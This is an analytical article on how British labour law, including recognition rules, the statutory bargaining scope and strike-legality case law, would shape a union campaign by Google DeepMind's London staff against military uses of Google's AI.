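The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind has tried in various ways to quell the union, and at first claimed that unions were undemocratic. Tech Newsday reported that John Chadfield of the CWU spoke to WIRED of "an increasingly deaf management". But the organisers also call management "timid" and say it has been reluctant to push hard against the union, especially since Sofia Liguori's resignation brought bad publicity in October.

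These accounts are compatible, because Google can follow the legal procedure and speak courteously while still hoping that the campaign fails. The organisers' version is hard to check because it comes from two anonymous employees who support the union, but they had no obvious reason to invent management's restraint. No British tribunal or CAC panel is known to have found that Google broke the rules on recognition at DeepMind. The engineer who is suing the company urged colleagues to join a union, but his claims concern his beliefs and his whistleblowing.

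The argument that unions are undemocratic was slightly stronger in May than the organisers acknowledge, because only members had voted and the CWU had not published how many there were. A secret ballot of all 1,200 people would answer it. But even a large vote for recognition would not refute DeepMind's legal argument that staff cannot negotiate over the contracts they work on.

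## Whether a union could bargain or strike over military work

Winning recognition would not oblige Google to negotiate about its military customers, because statutory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays. Workers can lawfully strike over a wider range of issues, including the duties their employer gives them, even if the employer has no obligation to bargain about them. But a strike aimed mainly at changing who buys Google's AI would probably be unlawful.

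### The limits of statutory bargaining

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the CAC on behalf of DeepMind's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. WIRED saw the application, so the coming vote will probably be a statutory ballot rather than a private one. If the unions win, Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* will determine what Google must negotiate.

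The schedule defines collective bargaining as "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win but did not change this definition, which was still in force in July 2026. The two sides can agree to bargain about other matters, before or after the CAC declares the unions recognised.

Parliament chose the short list deliberately. The bill that created the procedure in 1999 originally used a wider definition, which still applies elsewhere in the Act and includes discipline and the allocation of work. The government narrowed it in committee. Michael Wills, the minister responsible, called the new list "a minimalist selection" and expected both sides to find it so restrictive that they would agree on something better. His reasoning doesn't fit DeepMind very well, because an employer that wants to keep military contracts off the agenda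 has little reason to object to a short list.

Steinhorn reports DeepMind's legal argument that employees can negotiate only over holiday, pay and hours. This is correct about what the unions could force Google to discuss, but wrong if it means that the law prevents Google from discussing anything else. Google could agree to negotiate about the Pentagon at any time.

The main ruling on what counts as pay, hours or holidays is *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.com Ltd* (2017). The airline had to recognise the pilots' union but refused to negotiate about most of a proposed rostering system. It argued that its duty to negotiate covered only core entitlements that individual pilots could enforce under their contracts. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a proposal only has to relate to pay, hours or holidays in the ordinary sense of the words, although some connections will be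 "too remote or indirect".

The court gave performance-related pay as an example of a subject that involves more than a simple number. So the DeepMind unions could probably insist on discussing whether managers may cut the bonus of someone who declines military work. They could hardly bring the Pentagon agreement itself into the talks by arguing that its revenue helps pay salaries, because that connection is surely too remote.

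Jet2 remained free to reject any part of the roster proposal that it thought would damage its business. The CAC declared the union recognised in November 2010, but the Court of Appeal did not rule on what the airline had to discuss until January 2017.

### Where each demand falls

The table divides each of the campaign's demands into the part statutory bargaining would cover, the part the unions could rewrite as a term of employment, and the part that concerns how Google runs its business. Google does not have to bargain over the last two parts. The table separates them because employees may be able to strike over a term of employment and enforce it in court.

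| Demand | Covered by statutory bargaining | Possible term of employment | Company policy that Google may agree to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | Nothing | No employee has to build weapons or abusive surveillance tools | A ban across the whole company |
| End use by Israel and the US military | Nothing | No employee has to work on systems for these customers | Ending the contracts |
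| Create an independent ethics body | Nothing | Employees may ask the body to review their own assignments | The body's power over contracts |
| Allow refusal on moral grounds | The pay and bonuses of people who refuse | The right to refuse and to move to other work | Nothing essential |
| Protect whistleblowers | Nothing | Removal of the lifelong ban on criticising Google | A reporting channel to Alphabet's board |
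| Give assurances about automation | Shorter hours as an alternative to job cuts, and arguably severance pay | Retraining, or a period without compulsory redundancies | Where Google deploys AI |

Of the campaign's demands, the right to refuse fits British labour law best. The two demands about weapons and military customers are the hardest to fit, because rewriting them as terms of employment removes most of their content. Even if no one in London had to work on systems for the Israeli military, Google could still give the work to someone in California.

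In Britain, a collective agreement is legally binding between the union and the employer only if it is in writing and includes a statement that it is legally binding. But terms that suit an individual employment contract can become part of one, and the employee can then sue over them. A right to move to another project would probably qualify.

Individual employees probably could not enforce a promise not to supply an army. The Jet2 judgment discusses *Malone v British Airways* (2010), in which cabin crew tried to enforce a collective agreement on minimum crew numbers for each flight. The court held that the term was "binding only in honour", partly because a few employees could otherwise have grounded an aircraft. Google could make a similar argument if one researcher tried to stop a Pentagon contract. The unions would therefore need to ask for an agreement that binds Google to them directly,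 and for the company that signs the military contracts to be a party to it.

Google has shown no sign of wanting to extend bargaining to military work. Bot Mutiny reports that the CWU's John Chadfield told WIRED that management had passed the unions' request to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one. Neither mentioned any offer to discuss military work.

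### Redundancies caused by automation

ZNetwork reports a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation. The law already gives employees some protection here. An employer that proposes to make at least 20 people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies.

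When an employer has to consult on redundancies, it must consult the union it recognises for the affected employees or, if there is none, representatives those employees elect. Recognition would therefore give the CWU and Unite a formal role in redundancies, even though the subject is not on the statutory bargaining list. They could question the reasons for the cuts and propose alternatives. The employer must consult with a view to reaching agreement, but it can go ahead if the talks fail.

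The maximum penalty for failing to consult properly doubled on 6 April 2026 to 180 days' pay for each affected employee (Chapman, 2026, *First major Employment Rights Act measures come into force*). For someone earning £150,000 a year, that is about £74,000. Mishcon de Reya's *Employment Rights Act hub* lists a change to the collective consultation threshold among the measures still to come.

These rules apply only once an employer proposes job cuts. By then, Google might already have rebuilt a team's work around AI. A negotiated assurance could apply earlier. For example, it could require Google to offer retraining and to tell the unions when it plans to automate a substantial part of someone's job. Google might accept such a term more readily now than later. DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, so the term would have little effect on Google at first, although a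 company that expects to automate research may not want to limit its options.

### When a strike is legally protected

British workers have no general legal right to strike. A union that calls a strike normally commits a civil wrong by persuading employees to break their contracts, and the employer can ask a court to stop the strike. The union is immune if it acts in connection with a trade dispute and follows the rules on ballots and notice. It does not need recognition before calling a strike, so the CWU could ballot its DeepMind members on one before the recognition vote.

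Under section 244 of the 1992 Act, a trade dispute is a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects, including terms and conditions of employment, the duties of employment, the allocation of work, dismissals, discipline and union recognition. Because the list goes well beyond pay, hours and holidays, a strike for the right to refuse military projects could be lawful even though Google would not have to negotiate about that right.

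The employer's choice of customers is not on the list. The dispute may concern events abroad, but only if the workers taking action are likely to be affected by its outcome in one of the listed ways. An engineer who adapts models for the Pentagon could meet this condition, but a researcher who objects to Project Nimbus and does no work connected with it would find it much harder to do so.

The dispute must also be with the workers' own employer. In *Dimbleby v National Union of Journalists* (1984), the House of Lords treated companies in the same group as separate employers. DeepMind's London staff presumably work for a British subsidiary, while the Pentagon's agreement is with an American company. The unions would face less legal risk if they demanded something the British employer could grant by itself, such as a change to its staff's duties.

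A strike also has to meet these procedural rules:

1. The union gives the employer at least seven days' notice of the ballot, as Irwin Mitchell's *Navigating Trade Union reform* (2026) explains.
2. It ballots the members it expects to take part. At least half of those entitled to vote must do so, and most of the voters must support the action.
3. It gives the employer ten days' notice before the action begins. The ballot remains valid for 12 months.

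If the CWU balloted 300 members at DeepMind, at least 150 would have to vote. With exactly 150 votes, 76 would be enough to win. The recognition ballot has no such turnout rule. The government has promised to abolish the rule after reviewing the effects of electronic voting, but on 4 December the leaders of Unite and Unison were still pressing ministers to do so (Mahmood, 2026, *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule*). Unions have been able to use electronic and workplace ballots since 25 August, which should help them reach the threshold (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026, *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act*).

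Employees who join a lawful official strike now have special protection against dismissal for as long as the action lasts, according to Bowery's *ERA reforms in depth*. Until February 2026, that protection generally lasted 12 weeks. A ban on lesser penalties, such as denying a striker promotion, was due to take effect on 30 October. Employers can still withhold pay for time spent on strike, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK advances trade union balloting reforms* (2026).

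### BBC v Hearn and the missing contract term

In May 1977 the BBC planned to broadcast the FA Cup Final abroad through a satellite over the Indian Ocean, which would allow viewers in South Africa to watch. The Association of Broadcasting Staff, a union that opposed apartheid, threatened that its members would stop the transmission. The BBC asked the courts to prevent this.

The BBC won the case, *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, in the Court of Appeal just before the match. The court held that there was no trade dispute because the staff had objected to what the BBC was going to do with their work without asking for any change in their terms of employment.

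Lord Denning said the union could instead have asked for a clause under which its members were "not bound to take part" in broadcasts that people could watch in South Africa. If the BBC had refused the clause, or refused to discuss it, "that might be a trade dispute". The members' motive would have been the same, but the disagreement with their employer would have been about what their jobs required.

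DeepMind staff could follow the same approach in three steps:

1. The unions ask Google for a contract term stating that no employee has to develop or adapt AI for a military customer.
2. Google rejects the term or declines to discuss it.
3. The unions ballot their members on action to obtain the term.

The organisers already want a collective agreement to include a right to refuse, which is very close to Lord Denning's suggestion. A later ruling, *P v National Association of Schoolmasters/Union of Women Teachers* (2003), also helps them. Teachers had refused an instruction to teach a disruptive pupil, and the House of Lords accepted that this was a dispute about their "terms and conditions", a phrase it interpreted broadly. A DeepMind engineer who refuses an instruction to adapt Gemini for an army is in a similar position.

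But Lord Denning's remark was not needed to decide the case, and the law has become stricter since 1977. A dispute then only had to be connected with a subject on the statutory list, but in 1982 Parliament required it to relate "wholly or mainly" to one. The following year, the Court of Appeal applied the new test to the Post Office Engineering Union, one of the unions that later became the CWU. Its members had refused to connect a private competitor, Mercury, to British Telecom's network. The union said its members feared for their jobs. After examining the union's documents, the court concluded that the dispute probably arose from political objections to the government's policies, according to Brightmine's *Mercury Communications Ltd v (1) Scott-Garner (2) the Post Office Engineering Union* (1983).

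This ruling suggests that the DeepMind unions couldn't safely use fears about automation to justify a strike that was really about Israel or the Pentagon. A court would look at their letters, press releases and messages to members. Google would certainly quote the CWU's call to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Since February, unions no longer have to summarise the dispute on the ballot paper, but a court could still look at everything else they wrote.

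Demanding a contract term might not solve the problem either. In *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated demand into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer write it into employment contracts. The warning would probably apply to a term under which staff need not work for Google while it supplies any army, but it would not apply to a right to move off a specific military project, because that would directly change the employee's duties.

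Political motives do not automatically make a strike unlawful. According to Old Square Chambers, a judge in 1998 stopped a series of hospital strikes that he thought had a "wholly political flavour". The Court of Appeal upheld the order, but mainly because the union wanted guarantees for people a future private operator would employ. The court accepted that a union may oppose a policy and still have a genuine dispute about the policy's effects on its members.

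The DeepMind unions would therefore have a good chance of defending a strike for a specific right to refuse, provided that they asked for the right first and would stop striking if they got it. This limits the strategy's usefulness, because the unions would have to end the strike if Google granted the right, even though both militaries could continue to use Gemini.

### Research strikes and quiet resistance

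Computer Weekly reported in May that DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work expected to improve core products significantly but presumably continue other tasks. British law would normally classify this as industrial action short of a strike. The union would still have to hold a ballot, give notice, and ask members specifically whether they support action short of a strike.

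The idea appeals to researchers because it puts pressure on Google without stopping their work on medicine or safety. Most of them have no military project to refuse, but they could still take part. However, the link between Gemini and armies is also the plan's legal weakness. If staff stop improving Gemini until Google cancels its military contracts, the dispute is mainly about the company's customers. They have a much better case if their aim is to win a right to refuse military projects, because unions may withhold work unrelated to the employment term they want.

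The unions would also struggle to specify what participants should stop doing, because researchers often don't know in advance which experiment will lead to a significant improvement. The unions would need a clearer instruction, such as not to contribute code to Gemini or take part in training runs.

Staff who refuse only part of their work might lose more pay than they expect. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer refused to answer councillors' enquiries but did the rest of his job. The council had warned staff that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that the council owed him nothing for the period. Google could give a similar warning and pay nothing to researchers who worked on everything except Gemini.

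Colleagues abroad could not rely on a British ballot for protection. American law generally does not protect employees who stay at work but refuse part of their duties. A coordinated research strike would therefore be riskier for employees in California than for those in London.

Some employees might prefer to reduce their effort quietly, for instance by choosing unpromising experiments or delaying a useful result. Researchers have a lot of freedom over their work, and losing interest in a project is not misconduct, but deliberately holding back may breach their contracts. In 1972 the Court of Appeal ruled that railway workers had broken their contracts by following the rulebook in a way designed to disrupt the trains. An engineer who secretly withholds an improvement could similarly be dismissed, without the protection that a lawful ballot provides. If union officials encouraged this without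 a ballot, the union could also be sued.

Secrecy also weakens the protest. Google cannot respond to a demand if it thinks an experiment simply failed, and colleagues may lose trust in one another's results. An open research strike is more honest and puts more pressure on the company.

As of early December 2026, no research strike is publicly known, and neither union has announced a ballot for one. Quiet withholding may have happened, since it would be hard to detect, but there is no good evidence of it. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

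### How much leverage the staff have

Everyone Steinhorn interviewed thought the London researchers had unusual leverage, largely because they are hard to replace. Liguori added that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, so companies "cannot afford strikes". The interviewees all support the union, but DeepMind's concern about attrition suggests they are partly right.

The best precedent is from 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. At the time, Google had more to fear from its employees' anger than from the Pentagon's. Now it also has to consider what the government did to Anthropic.

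Current and former employees told Nolan that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the technology industry have since weakened their bargaining power. This is probably less true of DeepMind's researchers than of most Google staff, since DeepMind has avoided layoffs. Automation is a more serious threat to them. The employees who spoke to Steinhorn wanted to unionise before companies could claim AI had made researchers replaceable too. If they are right about where the technology is going, a strike would hurt Google less each year they wait.

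The most recent evidence against the staff having leverage is from 2026, when neither the February petition nor the April letter prevented the Pentagon agreement. Each had only hundreds of signatures, far fewer than in 2018, although the company had about twice as many employees. This shows that a few hundred signatures are not enough to change Google's policy. It is weaker evidence that a strike would fail, because Google can ignore a petition with almost no consequences but would lose research time if the same people stopped work.

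How much Google would lose from a strike depends on who took part. In 2025, 300 London staff were reportedly seeking to join the CWU. If they all went on strike, they would make up well under a tenth of DeepMind's worldwide workforce, and Google could move some of their work to other offices. But 30 people who understood a critical part of Gemini's training might delay a new model more than 300 people spread across unrelated projects. The unions could also time a strike for an important training run, because a successful ballot is valid for a year and Google is entitled to only ten days' notice.

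This kind of pressure is most likely to work if meeting the demand would cost Google less than the delay. Moving a few objectors to other projects would cost very little, so even a credible threat might win a right to refuse. Google could lose much of its government business if it ended Pentagon use, and a short strike by part of one office would probably not outweigh that loss. A court would also be more likely to stop a strike over Pentagon use than one over the right to refuse.
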